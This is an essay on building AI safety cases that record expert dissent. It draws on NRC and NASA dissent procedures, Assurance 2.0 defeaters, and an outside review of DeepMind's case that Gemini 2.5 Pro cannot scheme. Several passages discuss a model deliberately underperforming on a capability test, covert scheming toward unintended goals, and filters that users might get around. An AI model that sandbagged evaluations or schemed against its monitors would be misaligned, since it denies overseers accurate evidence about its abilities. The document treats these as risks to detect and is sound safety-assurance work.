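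For the other eight models, the team used a language model instructed to answer as five different cybersecurity specialists instead of a human panel. One human expert then checked for implausible values. On the ransomware model, where a comparison was possible, the simulated experts varied less than the real ones, and their estimates of quantities were up to 70 per cent lower. The human panel's estimate of the total increase in risk was in some cases more than ten times the simulated estimate. The spread around the other eight results therefore does not measure disagreement among specialists, and a safety case that cites those results should make this clear.

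Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions yet. They hope publishing the numbers will let specialists see exactly where they disagree. The benchmark results they treated as the state of the art date from October 2025 or earlier, so their view of current AI is already out of date. The companion paper on methods adds that the model probably underestimates total risk if rare, enormous losses are possible, because experts were asked how uncertain they were about the average, not about extreme events.

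### What to publish with a combined estimate

A reader can judge an aggregate only with enough information to take it apart. For the grid system, the developer should publish:

- **The rule and the weights**, with the reasons for them and the date of the choice. If the developer chose the rule after seeing the estimates, the safety case should admit it.
- **All five estimates and the reasons for them**, without names if the experts prefer. *Reference Case Methods for Expert Elicitation in Health Care Decision Making* also recommends recording how uncertain each expert is about their own estimate.
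- **The results under other rules.** The mean is 0.00203, the logarithmic pool is 0.0000788 and the median is 0.00003.
- **The influence of individual experts.** The fifth supplies 98.5 per cent of the mean, which falls to 0.0000375 without that estimate.
- **The weight at which the decision changes**, here about 0.097 for the fifth expert, and the evidence that the right weight is higher or lower.
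- **What the experts have in common**, such as the same test data, employer or theory of how the system could fail.

If a result passes under one reasonable rule and fails under another, the developer has not yet shown that the system meets the threshold. The developer could look for evidence on the fifth expert's theory, restrict what the system may do until that evidence arrives, or argue openly that the theory deserves a weight below 0.097. If it makes that argument, the fifth expert should have the chance to respond in the same document.

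## Recording a named dissent: practice in nuclear regulation and spaceflight

The fifth expert on the grid panel may read the developer's reply and still think the system is unsafe. If the developer has to decide anyway, the safety case should show who objected, why, and how the developer answered. The NRC and NASA both have written rules that let an employee put an objection on record and let managers go ahead despite it. The two agencies differ in who has to answer the objection and how far up the organization it can go.

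### Refusing to sign: the NRC's non-concurrence process

Before the NRC issues an inspection report or a safety evaluation, each responsible employee signs the draft to show agreement, a step called "concurrence". An employee who disagrees can file a non-concurrence instead. Under its directive on the process, the NRC (2020) allows this for employees who wrote the document, contributed to it, have to review it or appear on the signature list. Contractors cannot file one. Other employees may ask a manager for permission if they have information that would improve the decision.

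The employee normally has to try informal discussion first. If that fails, they have about five business days to fill in the first part of a form, giving their reasons, the possible effect on the agency's mission and a proposed alternative. They can also ask for a written evaluation. If they do, their supervisor adds comments. A coordinator agrees on a summary of the issues with the employee and writes an answer detailed enough for an independent reader to follow. The senior manager above the person who will sign the document approves the answer.

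The draft and the completed form then go back to everyone on the signature list. People who have already signed may withdraw their signatures after reading the objection, so colleagues as well as managers consider the dissenter's view. Except in rare cases, nobody may issue the document until the manager has signed the form.

The form accompanies any document that goes to the Commission, the group of up to five people who head the agency. In a paper on changes to plant inspections, for example, NRC staff told the commissioners about a non-concurrence over how inspectors separate minor findings from more serious ones. *Staff Requirements* (Herrera, 2026) records that the Commission approved changes to inspections and to how inspectors screen findings.

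The form's cover sheet shows whether the employee eventually signed, still refused, or accepted some changes but still refused. If the employee signs, the NRC keeps the form but removes any sign of the objection from the document, so later readers of the document can't tell that anyone disputed it.

Employees can also ask to have their names removed from the signature list. This doesn't record a formal dissent or require a written answer, but the supervisor must tell the signer and the others on the list about the disagreement.

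### Challenging a position the NRC has already taken

Once the NRC has signed a document, an employee who disagrees with it can file a "differing professional opinion". The NRC (2023) requires the filer to identify the position in dispute and where it appears, explain the disagreement, propose alternatives and assess what could happen if the agency keeps that position. The filer also rates the safety significance, complexity and urgency of the issue as high, medium or low.

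A panel, normally of three people, reviews the filing. If the filer supplied a list of candidates, one member comes from that list. The chair cannot be the filer's immediate supervisor or that supervisor's boss, and the panel should as far as possible exclude anyone who helped form the disputed position. The panel and the filer agree on a summary of the issues, which sets the scope of the review. The panel should not consider the filer's qualifications or possible motives.

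The panel only advises. The director of the office that produced the document, or a deputy, normally makes the decision and must explain it in writing. An employee who disagrees has 15 business days to appeal.

| | Non-concurrence (2020 directive) | Differing professional opinion (2023 directive) |
|---|---|---|
| When | While the document awaits signatures | After the NRC has established a position |
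| Who may file | Employees involved in the document | Most employees, and contractors |
| Who answers | The senior manager above the signer | An office director or regional administrator, or a deputy |
| Time allowed | The document's own schedule, extended if necessary | A goal of 135 business days, of which the panel has 75 for its report |
| Appeal | None, but the employee can later file a differing professional opinion | To the executive director for operations or the Commission, with a goal of 77 business days; not open to contractors |
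| Publication | Management decides, if the employee asks for release | Management decides, once the case has closed |

Both directives forbid harassment, retaliation and discrimination against people who use the process. Employees can prepare a filing during working hours, and managers must not count it against them in performance appraisals. Employees who think a manager has punished them for filing can complain to the NRC's inspector general or to the US Office of Special Counsel, an independent federal agency. Someone who wants to stay unnamed can submit a differing professional opinion through a manager who acts as a go-between, but the programme does not accept fully anonymous filings. Filers must still carry out work that follows from a decision they opposed.

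### Michael Peck and the earthquake standard at Diablo Canyon

Diablo Canyon is a two-reactor nuclear plant on the central California coast, owned by the Pacific Gas and Electric Company (PG&E). Michael Peck was the NRC's senior resident inspector there for about five years. In 2008 geologists identified the Shoreline fault, less than a kilometre from the reactors. In January 2011 PG&E reported that this fault and two others nearby could each shake the site with a peak acceleration of roughly 0.6 to 0.7 g.

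The plant had two earthquake standards. PG&E had designed it for an earthquake of 0.4 g, using conservative methods to calculate the stress on equipment. During construction, geologists had found the larger Hosgri fault offshore, so the NRC also required an evaluation at 0.75 g and accepted less conservative methods for it.

PG&E and NRC managers compared the new estimates with 0.75 g and concluded that the earlier Hosgri evaluation covered them. Peck compared them with 0.4 g, which he argued was the licence's standard for safely shutting down the reactors. He argued that the Hosgri evaluation was an exception for one fault. Nobody had shown that the safety equipment would pass at 0.7 g under the stricter methods, and he wanted the reactors shut down until PG&E showed this or the NRC changed the licence. His non-concurrence on an inspection report had not changed the agency's position, and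 in July 2013 he filed a differing professional opinion.

The panel agreed with the managers. It treated the Hosgri evaluation as an accepted part of the plant's rules. It also relied on a 2012 analysis in which the NRC found that shaking from the Shoreline fault would stay within the levels PG&E had already evaluated. It saw no immediate or significant safety concern. The director of the NRC's reactor office rejected Peck's position in May 2014, and Peck appealed. Mark Satorius, then executive director for operations, turned down the appeal in September 2014, about fourteen months after the original filing.

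The public learned of the filing on 25 August 2014, while the appeal was still pending, when the Associated Press reported on a copy it had obtained. The NRC released the case file in September, after Satorius's decision, which let outsiders compare Peck's argument with the official answers. Without the leak, they would have learned of the filing only after the agency had decided the appeal.

The file is useful because it shows that the dispute was about which standard applied. Both sides worked with similar estimates of the shaking, so further study of the fault could not have settled it. A ruling on the standard could have, and so could a calculation of how the equipment would perform at 0.7 g under the stricter methods. In March 2015 PG&E sent the NRC a new hazard study that used the SSHAC method to re-estimate how strongly the ground might shake, but Peck had raised a different question,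 about the licence.

Peck's argument also resembles the starting point of a safety case, because it left the burden of proof with PG&E. He claimed that the company had not yet shown, by the standard he thought binding, that an earthquake would not damage the plant, and he did not have to prove that one would.

### The NRC's changes in 2025 and 2026

In the ADVANCE Act of 2024, Congress told the NRC to keep the effect of differing opinions on decisions and schedules in proportion to their safety significance. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Report on Improving NRC Organizational Culture* (2025) also called for faster handling of such opinions on that basis. The NRC introduced a revised programme on 6 March 2026 (Nuclear News, *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program*, 2026).

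The NRC now aims to finish a non-concurrence in 11 to 15 business days, compared with 59 in the past. Its target for a differing professional opinion is 11 to 21 business days, down from a previous target of 135 that it did not always meet. Staff use a new screening tool to rank each case by safety significance, check whether the agency has already dealt with the issue, and assign people to work only on that case until they finish. Mike King, the executive director for operations, said that many past cases had not been very significant for safety and that the reviews would remain thorough.

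A faster answer can help the dissenter. One that takes fourteen months is of little use if the reactor runs throughout, and an AI developer may have replaced the model by then. Assigning staff full-time should save time without weakening the review. But the evidence that three weeks is enough comes from two pilot cases, which averaged 7.5 business days. Both were non-concurrences. Under the 2023 directive, a panel reviewing a differing professional opinion had 75 business days for its report alone.

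The screening tool raises another problem, because the dispute may be about safety significance itself. Peck thought operating above the licensed standard was serious enough to justify a shutdown, while the panel saw no significant safety concern. Anyone ranking his filing at the start would have had to take a side on part of that dispute. A developer that screens dissents should let the dissenter challenge the ranking.

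Other changes may affect protection for filers. The 2023 directive lists the union's grievance procedure among the ways to complain of retaliation. That route may have closed in August 2025, when the NRC (2025) removed references to the union agreement from the directive governing its directives system, under an executive order on federal labour relations. FedScoop's *NRC efficiency plan to reuse DOE, DOD data met with skepticism* reports a proposed 24.2 per cent cut in funding for the inspector general's office, which investigates claims of retaliation. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told senators that the agency had lost 510 employees in 16 months, many of them senior specialists, and hired 59. These losses leave fewer people who can spot a mistake or sit on a panel.

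### Added comments on the reactor safety committee's letters

The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a group of specialists who advise the Commission on reactor safety, has a simpler arrangement. Its members cannot use the non-concurrence process. The committee sends its conclusions in a letter, and any member who disagrees with part of it, or agrees for different reasons, can attach signed "additional comments". The NRC publishes the letter with the comments.

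The commissioners therefore read the majority and minority views at the same time, without anyone having to leak the dissent or file an appeal. Members don't need a manager's permission to object, and most are part-time advisers whose careers don't depend on the staff whose work they review. But a member may not get an answer, because NRC staff usually reply to the committee's recommendations and can pass over one member's comments.

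The comments also depend on the committee writing a letter. The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026) describes a rule the NRC published on 17 November 2026, which limits the committee to reviews the agency considers legally required and to "novel or noteworthy" safety issues. The rule takes effect on 1 February 2027 unless the NRC receives significant adverse comments. It removes the requirement to send licence renewals to the committee and ends the committee's regular reviews of the NRC's safety research. The committee's chairman, Greg Halnon, supported the change as consistent with the committee's mission. But a member who objects to a routine renewal would have no committee letter to attach a comment to.

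### NASA after Columbia

NASA's process followed the loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003. Foam from the fuel tank struck the left wing during launch, and the shuttle broke up on re-entry sixteen days later, killing all seven astronauts. The investigation board found that engineers had made three requests for pictures of the wing in orbit, but managers never obtained any. One engineer, Rodney Rocha, wrote an email strongly criticising the decision not to get the pictures, but did not send it to the managers.

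NASA afterwards gave engineering and safety officials a line of authority separate from that of the managers responsible for a project's budget and schedule. It also wrote a dissent procedure into its rules for managing space programmes. Team members who have taken part in a discussion can agree with the decision, disagree but fully support it, or disagree and formally ask a higher level of management to review it. A formal dissent is for issues that the dissenter considers important enough to need such a review.

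If there is time, the two sides write a joint document that sets out the facts they agree on, their different positions, the reasons for each position and its likely effects, and their recommendations. Representatives of both sides approve it before it goes to the next level of management, and the level above that is notified. In an emergency, they can present the same material orally and write it up afterwards. The manager's decision becomes part of the project's record. A dissenter who is still dissatisfied can appeal level by level, up to the head of NASA.

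A case of the second option, disagreeing but supporting the decision, became public in June 2006, before the launch of the shuttle Discovery. NASA's chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and its head of safety, Bryan O'Connor, both recorded a "no-go" at the flight readiness review. They wanted engineers to redesign parts of the tank that might shed foam. But they did not appeal when NASA's administrator, Michael Griffin, decided to launch, because they thought that if the shuttle was damaged, the crew could shelter on the International Space Station and return safely another way. Discovery flew in July and landed safely.

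A risk may be too high even if nothing goes wrong on one flight, so the safe landing doesn't show that the two men were wrong. Their statement was more informative than a yes or no because a reader could tell which part of the safety argument they disputed. They thought the launch put the shuttle at unnecessary risk but did not think it endangered the crew. They also explained why they were not taking the matter further, so nobody could mistake their restraint for agreement.

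In the NRC's process, the filer and the agency agree only on a summary of the issues. NASA's joint document requires the two sides to list the facts they accept, which makes them more likely to discover that they have read different test results. But a junior employee may find it hard to negotiate every sentence with a manager. A developer could have the two sides draft only the facts together and let the dissenter write their own reasons.

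### Do these channels work?

There is little evidence on the results of these practices. King told Nuclear News that staff use the NRC's two formal channels about ten times a year or less, while the agency makes thousands of decisions. Supervisors may resolve nearly every disagreement informally, or employees may expect no benefit from filing or fear for their careers. The agency does not require written records of informal discussions, so the number of filings cannot show which explanation is right.

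Reviewers have repeatedly found problems. The inspector general audited the programme for differing professional opinions in 2000, and a special panel reviewed it in 2002. The NRC rewrote the directive in 2004 to include changes they had recommended. Later, the NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of NRC's Non-Concurrence Process* recommended that managers define what they expected of the process, explain it clearly to staff and add detailed guidance to the directive.

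Fear of retaliation has also been a lasting concern. The NRC's early *Proposed policy and procedures for differing professional opinions* promised protection against retaliation "in any form". The NRC commissioned a study of reprisal in 2018, and the directives of 2020 and 2023 both cite that study and staff surveys among the reasons for their revisions. The written promise evidently did not remove the fear, which is one reason for a developer to survey its staff as well as count the dissents they file.

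The most useful statistic would be the share of dissents that changed something. The NRC could calculate part of it from the cover sheets of its non-concurrence forms, which record whether the employee was satisfied. A high share would not prove that the process is good, because employees may file only the objections they are sure to win. A share close to zero over many years would suggest that managers either are very often right or don't listen.

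A dissent can lead to changes even when it isn't fully accepted. In the 1990s the NRC engineer Joram Hopenfeld objected to rules that let plants operate with certain flaws in their steam generator tubes. The agency eventually asked its reactor safety committee to review his case. In 2001 a group of the committee's members accepted the rules' general approach but found merit in several of his concerns, and the NRC started further work on them. This took about a decade.

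Some staff have raised concerns outside the NRC's internal channels. In 2016, seven NRC electrical engineers petitioned the agency as private citizens about a weakness in reactors' power supply. Anyone can file such a petition, and it is usually public from the start. The engineers' choice suggests that they saw some advantage in this route, although it doesn't show that the internal channels would have failed them.

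#### Protection for the institution, or accountability?

A critic could argue from the NRC's rules that the process mainly protects the agency. The official who decides usually heads the office whose document is in dispute, and can ignore the panel. The records stay restricted until the case closes, and management then decides whether to publish them. The NRC's *2002 Special Review Panel Report* (2002), on how well the programme worked, came from a panel with four senior managers and one union representative under a deputy director. At the end of the process, the agency can say that it considered the objection, which may reassure outsiders more than its answer justifies.

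But an organisation that has to answer dissent in writing takes a risk. If managers dismiss an argument badly, their names are on the dismissal, and the NRC keeps the file of a differing professional opinion for 30 years. Congress can also ask for the files. In a letter published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026), Marcy Kaptur and Patty Murray, the senior Democrats on the subcommittees that fund the agency, requested every non-concurrence and differing professional opinion on its current reforms, with management's responses. The reforms include 27 rulemakings and 71 guidance documents. Kaptur and Murray could not easily have made that request if staff had only objected in meetings.

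The reply to a dissent is persuasive only if someone independent reads it while it can still affect the decision. Peck's case file let outsiders examine the NRC's reasoning, but the reactors ran throughout the review. A safety case should therefore include unresolved dissents and the replies to them when it goes to the decision-maker, and an outside reviewer should receive both. Whoever decides the appeal should not manage the team whose work is in dispute. These safeguards matter at least as much inside AI companies, where the employer often has a commercial interest in the release.

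### What to put in a dissent entry

A usable entry has five parts, most of which already appear in the NRC's forms or NASA's joint document. The last part was the one most needed in the Diablo Canyon dispute. The example below reuses the panel of eight, where one specialist put the risk at 20 per cent and her colleague put it at 1 per cent. In this version, the colleague is also the developer's head of testing.

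| Part | What it should contain | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Claim disputed | The exact sentence, and the version of the safety case it comes from | "A model with the dangerous ability would have scored above 60." |
| Reasons | The dissenter's argument and evidence, in words they have approved | In several transcripts the model remarks that the questions look like a test. She puts the chance that it held back at 40 per cent, and the chance that it has the ability if it did at 50 per cent. |
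| Effect on the conclusion | What the decision would be if the dissenter is right | The risk is 20 per cent, above the threshold of 5 per cent, so the release should wait. |
| Answer | A reply to each reason from a named person, and any action taken | The head of testing says that the model made similar remarks on harmless questions and answered those well. He puts the chance that it held back at 2 per cent, and the risk at 1 per cent. |
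| Evidence that would settle it | A test or ruling, and what each side would conclude from each result | A test for deliberate underperformance, with the results worked out in advance |

The authors can check whether the proposed evidence would really settle the matter. Suppose the test detects nine in ten models that hold back and never wrongly accuses one that does not. If it finds nothing, the specialist's estimate that the model held back should fall to

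(0.40 × 0.1) / (0.40 × 0.1 + 0.60) = 0.0625

Her estimate of the risk then falls to about 3 per cent, below the threshold. If the test finds that the model held back, both she and the head of testing should put the risk at 50 per cent. They would agree about the release after either result, so the developer has a strong reason to run the test first. If the test detected only half of the models that hold back, a clean result would leave her estimate at 12.5 per cent and the dispute would continue.

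Some disputes, such as an objection to the threshold itself, need a ruling instead of a test. For these, the last part should name the person or body that can make the ruling. Peck's dispute over the licence was partly of this kind.

The entry also needs a date, the dissenter's name or role, and a note of whether the dissenter supports the decision despite the objection or wants someone higher up to review it. Experts who fear for their jobs may ask to be listed by role only, as long as someone trustworthy knows who they are and can pass on questions. The dissenter should see the answer to the objection before publication and be able to add a short reply. Recording an objection is separate from judging how much weight it deserves, so writers should not shorten an entry because they expect the reviewer to reject the objection.

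Dissent entries should remain in the safety case after the parties resolve them, marked with the date and the reason. Otherwise a later team may repeat a mistake somebody already found, or retrain the model without knowing that an old objection depended on its training. If there are no entries, the authors should state how many people could have filed one, and how, because a reader cannot otherwise tell whether people agreed or just stayed silent.

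## Putting disagreement into the structure of a safety case

If a developer carefully records every dissent in an appendix but leaves the main argument unchanged, a board member who reads only the argument may never learn that an expert disputes one of its claims. Safety engineers have developed ways to attach an objection to the disputed step, so that the authors have to address it before they can call the conclusion supported.

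### Claims, arguments and evidence

Engineers often draw a safety case as a tree. The claim that matters to the decision-maker is at the top, and more specific claims branch below it, down to evidence such as test results. An argument is the reason the items on one level are enough to establish the claim above them.

Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, build their trees from three kinds of step. Each step breaks a claim into parts, replaces it with a similar claim that is easier to check, or supports it directly with evidence. For example, they take the claim that a developer would detect a new kind of AI-assisted cyberattack and take its model offline within seven days. They break this into three smaller claims: the developer detects the attack within one day, revises its safety case within five days, and shuts down the model within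 one more. These add up to seven days only if nobody pauses between them, so they add that condition as a side-claim, an assumption the step needs in order to work.

Suppose the evidence for the one-day shutdown is a successful drill, and an expert doubts that managers would follow the procedure when a real shutdown would lose them customers. If her doubt appears only in an appendix, the drill still seems to support the shutdown claim, which supports the seven-day claim, which supports the conclusion that the model is safe to release. A reader would have to trace those connections to see how much depends on her being wrong. *Integrating confidence and assurance arguments* similarly criticizes safety documents that hide their weak points to look better, calling the result a "paper exercise".

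### How Assurance 2.0 handles an objection

Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby proposed a stricter method in their manifesto *Assurance 2.0* (2020). Authors who use it first build the argument for safety, then search for defeaters, and finally assess any remaining doubts. The search is meant to counter confirmation bias, since people who write a safety case for their own system usually want it to succeed. Engineers have always questioned their own arguments, but *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) notes that they often do so without writing anything down.

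*Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) distinguishes three types of defeater by what they attack. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the claim is false, for instance that the developer took nine days to shut down a model last year. An undermining defeater is a reason to doubt the evidence, for instance that half the drill's log is missing. An undercutting defeater is a reason to think the evidence doesn't establish the claim, even if the evidence is accepted. The expert who thinks managers behave differently in a drill is raising an undercutting defeater, so completing the log would not answer her objection.

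The authors attach each defeater to the step it disputes and record what became of it.

| Record | When the authors may use it | Effect on the disputed claim |
|---|---|---|
| Open | Nobody has finished investigating the objection | Unsupported, and so is every claim that depends on it |
| Answered | The authors have refuted the objection with evidence of their own | Supported, if no other defeater is open |
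| Residual doubt | The doubt that remains is minor, and the authors have assessed the risk and justified accepting it | Supported, with the doubt on record |
| Fatal | The objection holds and is too serious to accept | False if the objection contradicts the claim directly, otherwise unsupported |

One open objection near the bottom of the tree can therefore leave the top claim unsupported, even if all the other branches are sound. If an objection is fatal, the developer has to change the system or the argument. The answer to a defeater can be a small safety case with its own claims and evidence, which other people can challenge with further defeaters. *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation in Assurance 2.0* (2024) recommends keeping these exchanges for later assessors.

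Assurance 2.0 requires a risk assessment for each residual doubt, but Barrett, Fox and colleagues found no procedure for making one. In their example, the developer monitors for new kinds of attack because nobody can predict them. If somebody doubts the monitoring, assessing that doubt requires estimating the risk from the same unpredictable attacks.

The records are also all-or-nothing. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) points out that a defeater of this kind either refutes its target or leaves it unchanged, so the record cannot show that an objection is partly persuasive. Someone also has to decide when an objection counts as answered, and the team that wrote the argument has an interest in saying that it does. A safety case should therefore show whether the dissenter accepts the answer. If she does not, someone outside that team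 should decide whether to close the defeater.

### A worked example with three experts

A developer wants to release a model to the public for six months. Its top claim is that no user will get substantial help with a certain dangerous task during that time. The argument has three parts:

1. The model answered 12 of 200 test questions correctly. The evidence is the test record.
2. A model has to answer at least 60 correctly before it gives a beginner substantial help. The evidence comes from trials with beginners.
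3. Nobody will raise the score to 60 within six months by improving the prompts or the software around the model. The evidence is that the developer's testers tried and failed.

A side-claim states that the public will get the same model that the testers examined.

Three experts review the argument. All three accept the first two claims and the side-claim. Experts A and B also trust the testers' work on the third claim. Expert C thinks the tests understate the model's ability, because the testers had only a week and lacked tools that outsiders will have. So she attaches an undercutting defeater to the third claim. She accepts that the testers failed but denies that this shows others would fail too.

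The authors ask each expert for the largest improvement they consider plausible, then run the argument with each answer.

| Expert | Largest plausible gain in correct answers | Highest score | Claim that the score stays below 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 22 | Holds |
| B | 20 | 32 | Holds |
| C | 70 | 82 | Fails |

If C had answered 40, the highest score would be 52 and the claim would hold under every view. The authors could then report this and the margin of eight questions without settling who is right. But C answered 70, so they can't claim that. Averaging the three gains would give a score of about 45, which passes only because averaging hides her objection. The authors have four ways to proceed.

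They can gather evidence. The developer gives a second team a month and the tools that outsiders will have, and the experts say in advance what they would conclude from each result. C expects such a team to find most of the possible gain. If it reaches only 25, she will lower her largest plausible gain to 30, which gives a highest score of 42, and the claim will hold under all three views. A score of 60 or more would prove A and B wrong. A score of 50 might leave the experts' views unchanged, and the authors would then need one of the other options.

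The developer can add a safeguard, such as a filter that blocks requests about the task. The safety case then relies both on the model's inability and on what safety researchers call a control argument, in which the model may have the ability but users can't reach it. This requires evidence that the filter catches reworded requests and that users can't get around it. The filter makes little difference if A and B are right, but everything depends on it if C is right, so reviewers should test it on the assumption that C is right.

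Narrowing the claim may take less work. Suppose C thinks that users without outside tools could add at most 40 correct answers in three months. A claim limited to three months and to a version that cannot connect to such tools would hold under all three views, with a highest score of 52. The developer then has to restrict the release in the same way, because the narrower claim does not support a broader release.

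The last option is for a named person to accept the doubt. Under Assurance 2.0, the authors may do this only with a minor doubt, and C's original objection is not minor, because if she is right the model gives substantial help to anyone who asks. The developer's chief executive may still decide to release the model. In that case the safety case should show the claim as unsupported and name the executive who went ahead anyway. After a reassuring result from the second team, a residual doubt could be appropriate:

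> Expert C still thinks a user with unusual skill might raise the score further than the second team did. The head of safety accepts this doubt until 1 March, because the team's best score was 25 and the limit is 60. The acceptance ends earlier if anyone reports a score above 40.

### Eliminative argumentation and risk cases

Some engineers use eliminative argumentation, in which they list every reason why a safety case's top claim could be false and then try to rule out each one. Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein, in *Eliminative Induction*, proposed judging confidence in the case by how many of these reasons have been eliminated. Goodenough (2015), in a later talk, *Confidence About Evidence and Its Role in an Argument*, defined confidence as "absence of doubt". This approach suits a dissenter because her objection becomes part of the argument. The software company BlackBerry QNX used it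 to certify its operating system in 2018, after preparing earlier safety cases in other ways, and reported that it seemed to make the case more honest. This is a company's account of its own product, though the company also admits that such openness may not help anyone trying to get an inadequate product certified.

The main difficulty is that nobody can know whether the list of doubts is complete, but counting the doubts also causes a problem. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) explains that Goodenough and colleagues suggested writing confidence as the number of resolved defeaters out of the total, so that 19|20 means one of twenty is still open. A hurried reader could take this for 95 per cent confidence, even if the open defeater is C's, which would leave the top claim with no support at all. A safety case's authors could also improve the ratio to 39|40 by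 adding twenty trivial doubts and answering them. Barrett, Fox and colleagues also leave open whether answering an objection should raise confidence above its original level or only restore it. For a reader who has to weigh a dissent, the list of open defeaters is more useful than the count.

Another proposal is a separate risk case, a document arguing that the system is dangerous. Clymer and colleagues suggested in 2024 that reviewers of AI systems consider one alongside the safety case, and the *International AI Safety Report* cited the idea. Barrett, Fox and colleagues give the best argument for it, though they apply it to outside challengers in general. As in a court, the biases of a developer who wants to show that the system is safe and a critic who wants to show the opposite at least partly cancel out.

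Feakins and colleagues object that authorities such as the UK Ministry of Defence have reviewed and rejected risk cases, and that engineers first designed them to replace safety cases, not to accompany them. The second objection is weak, because a method designed as a replacement could still work as a supplement. A more practical worry is that the two documents may not address the same claims, so the reader again has to work out which steps are in dispute. A risk case could also shift the burden of proof to the critics. If they lack the time or access to make a strong case, a board may treat their failure as evidence that the system is safe.

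Assurance 2.0 includes a smaller version of the same idea, the counter-case, which is a structured argument against a particular claim in the safety case, kept next to the step it disputes. A full risk case, however, has the advantage of starting from possible harms. A critic who thinks the developer has overlooked a danger may find no step to object to in a safety case, unless it includes a side-claim that its list of dangers is complete. Authors who use defeaters should always include that side-claim, so that critics can attach objections about omissions.

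### Putting a number on confidence

Barrett, Fox and colleagues wanted to give decision-makers a figure for how far they should trust a safety case's top claim, as distinct from the risk itself. The figure is like the 95 per cent confidence we can place in a weather forecaster whose predictions of sunshine are wrong one day in twenty.

They used the claim about detecting an attack and shutting down the model within seven days. The fragment has seven parts that need a probability: the support that the evidence gives to each of the three smaller claims, a side-claim for each of those, and the side-claim that nobody pauses. Assurance 2.0 offers two rules for combining them:

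product: P = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₇

sum of doubts: P ≥ 1 − [(1 − p₁) + (1 − p₂) + … + (1 − p₇)]

The product rule assumes that the parts are independent, and the sum of doubts gives a lower limit on confidence. The team tried invented figures, including 60, 90 and 80 per cent for the three pieces of evidence. The product rule gave 20 per cent confidence in the seven-day claim, and the sum of doubts gave zero. To reach 95 per cent under either rule, each of the seven parts would need about 99.3 per cent. A full safety case has many more parts, and with a hundred, each would need about 99.95 per cent.

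The team concluded that such figures would be very hard to reach, and that nobody yet knows whether practical methods could provide the confidence needed where the harm could be catastrophic. But they found that working out the figures can improve a safety case, because it makes people examine each step. Under the rules, however, each new claim that carries any doubt lowers the total, so a thorough argument can score worse than a careless one. Bloomfield and Rushby allow authors to correct for this with an adjustment factor, but choosing the factor is another subjective judgement.

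#### Assessors who disagree

Barrett, Fox and colleagues treat differences between assessors mainly as a source of unreliability. To reduce it, they replaced human experts with a Delphi panel of fifty copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, a small language model, and gave the copies roles such as economist or policy analyst. The copies estimated probabilities for up to five rounds, stopping early if the standard deviation of their estimates fell below ten percentage points. The final figure was a mean weighted toward the copies whose answers changed least between rounds.

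The panel estimated the probability that each of eight objections to a cybersecurity safety case would hold. Seven of the estimates were between 62 and 73 per cent, and one was 19 per cent. When the team repeated the process ten times, the results had standard deviations of only 4 to 7 points.

That shows the procedure is repeatable, but it is weak evidence of what fifty specialists would think. All the panel members were copies of the same model, and SaferAI's simulated cybersecurity specialists varied less than the real ones. The weighting is questionable too, because an expert who ignores every argument gets more weight than one who changes her estimate for a good reason. On 100 forecasting questions whose answers were already known, the panel was better calibrated than users of the forecasting site Metaculus. Its forecasts also tended to be wrong more often when the copies disagreed,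 although the result fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.053). If that pattern is real, authors have a reason to publish the spread of answers along with the mean.

#### False precision

Critics of numerical confidence argue that the figures look more exact than the judgements behind them. In the seven-part example, 99.3 per cent confidence in each part gives 95 per cent overall, while 98 per cent in each gives only 87. The total therefore depends on judgements such as whether a company's promise to shut down a model deserves 98 or 99.3 per cent, and no assessor can tell which is right.

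Barrett, Fox and colleagues fairly report the criticism of numerical methods. They cite a study by Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway, who found that the inventors of such methods usually illustrate them with examples instead of testing them, and that some methods can give implausible results. In interviews with 19 practitioners, 13 viewed numerical methods negatively and only one viewed them positively. That person had found that experts could give useful figures for a Bayesian network, a model of how one uncertain claim affects another.

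Bloomfield and Rushby reply that their method is more cautious because it lets authors calculate confidence only after checking the logic and dealing with the defeaters. But they too think the absolute figures mean little, and they recommend them mainly for comparing versions of an argument. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) summarizes their approach and states that confidence cannot be reduced to a single measurement.

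The figures may still help a developer decide what to investigate first, since a rough ranking is enough for that decision. Barrett, Fox and colleagues suggest starting with objections that are likely to hold, would most weaken the argument and take little effort to check. A safety case that reports "95 per cent confidence" to a board should at least show how the total changes when each expert's figures in turn replace the average.

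### The outside review of Google DeepMind's safety case

Stephen Barrett, who led the work on confidence, also led a test of Assurance 2.0 on a published AI safety case. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind’s Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues, 2026) examines Google DeepMind's argument that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, that is, by covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend.

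DeepMind's argument has two branches. The first is that, to cause severe harm, a misaligned model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and basic situational awareness, meaning some understanding of what it is and how people are using and monitoring it. The second is that the model lacks at least one of these abilities, which DeepMind supported with tests of each.

#### What the reviewers did

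Six people worked on the review for about a day a week over three months. They first read the safety case separately and wrote down their doubts. They then checked what the case covered and whether each step followed. For this, two members took one branch each and then criticised each other's work. The team also weighed the evidence, searched for counter-examples and wrote three counter-cases. DeepMind explained the intended meaning of the top claim before the project and could comment on a draft of the paper, but had little other contact with the team.

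The reviewers numbered each defeater to match the claim it disputed. Their published list has 20 defeaters, ten of which DeepMind had already identified. DeepMind had said its argument would still hold in the near future. The reviewers took this to mean that DeepMind accepted the remaining risks, but found no estimate of those risks and no explanation of why they were acceptable. The ten defeaters therefore did not qualify as residual doubts under Assurance 2.0.

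#### How the concerns affected the claim

The top claim was that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned". The reviewers objected that this claim was far broader than DeepMind's argument, which covered only harm through scheming and only internal use. DeepMind's paper did not define "severe harm", so the reviewers had to set their own thresholds, including losses above one billion dollars or more than 100 deaths. They also could not tell whether "internal" meant DeepMind or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees.

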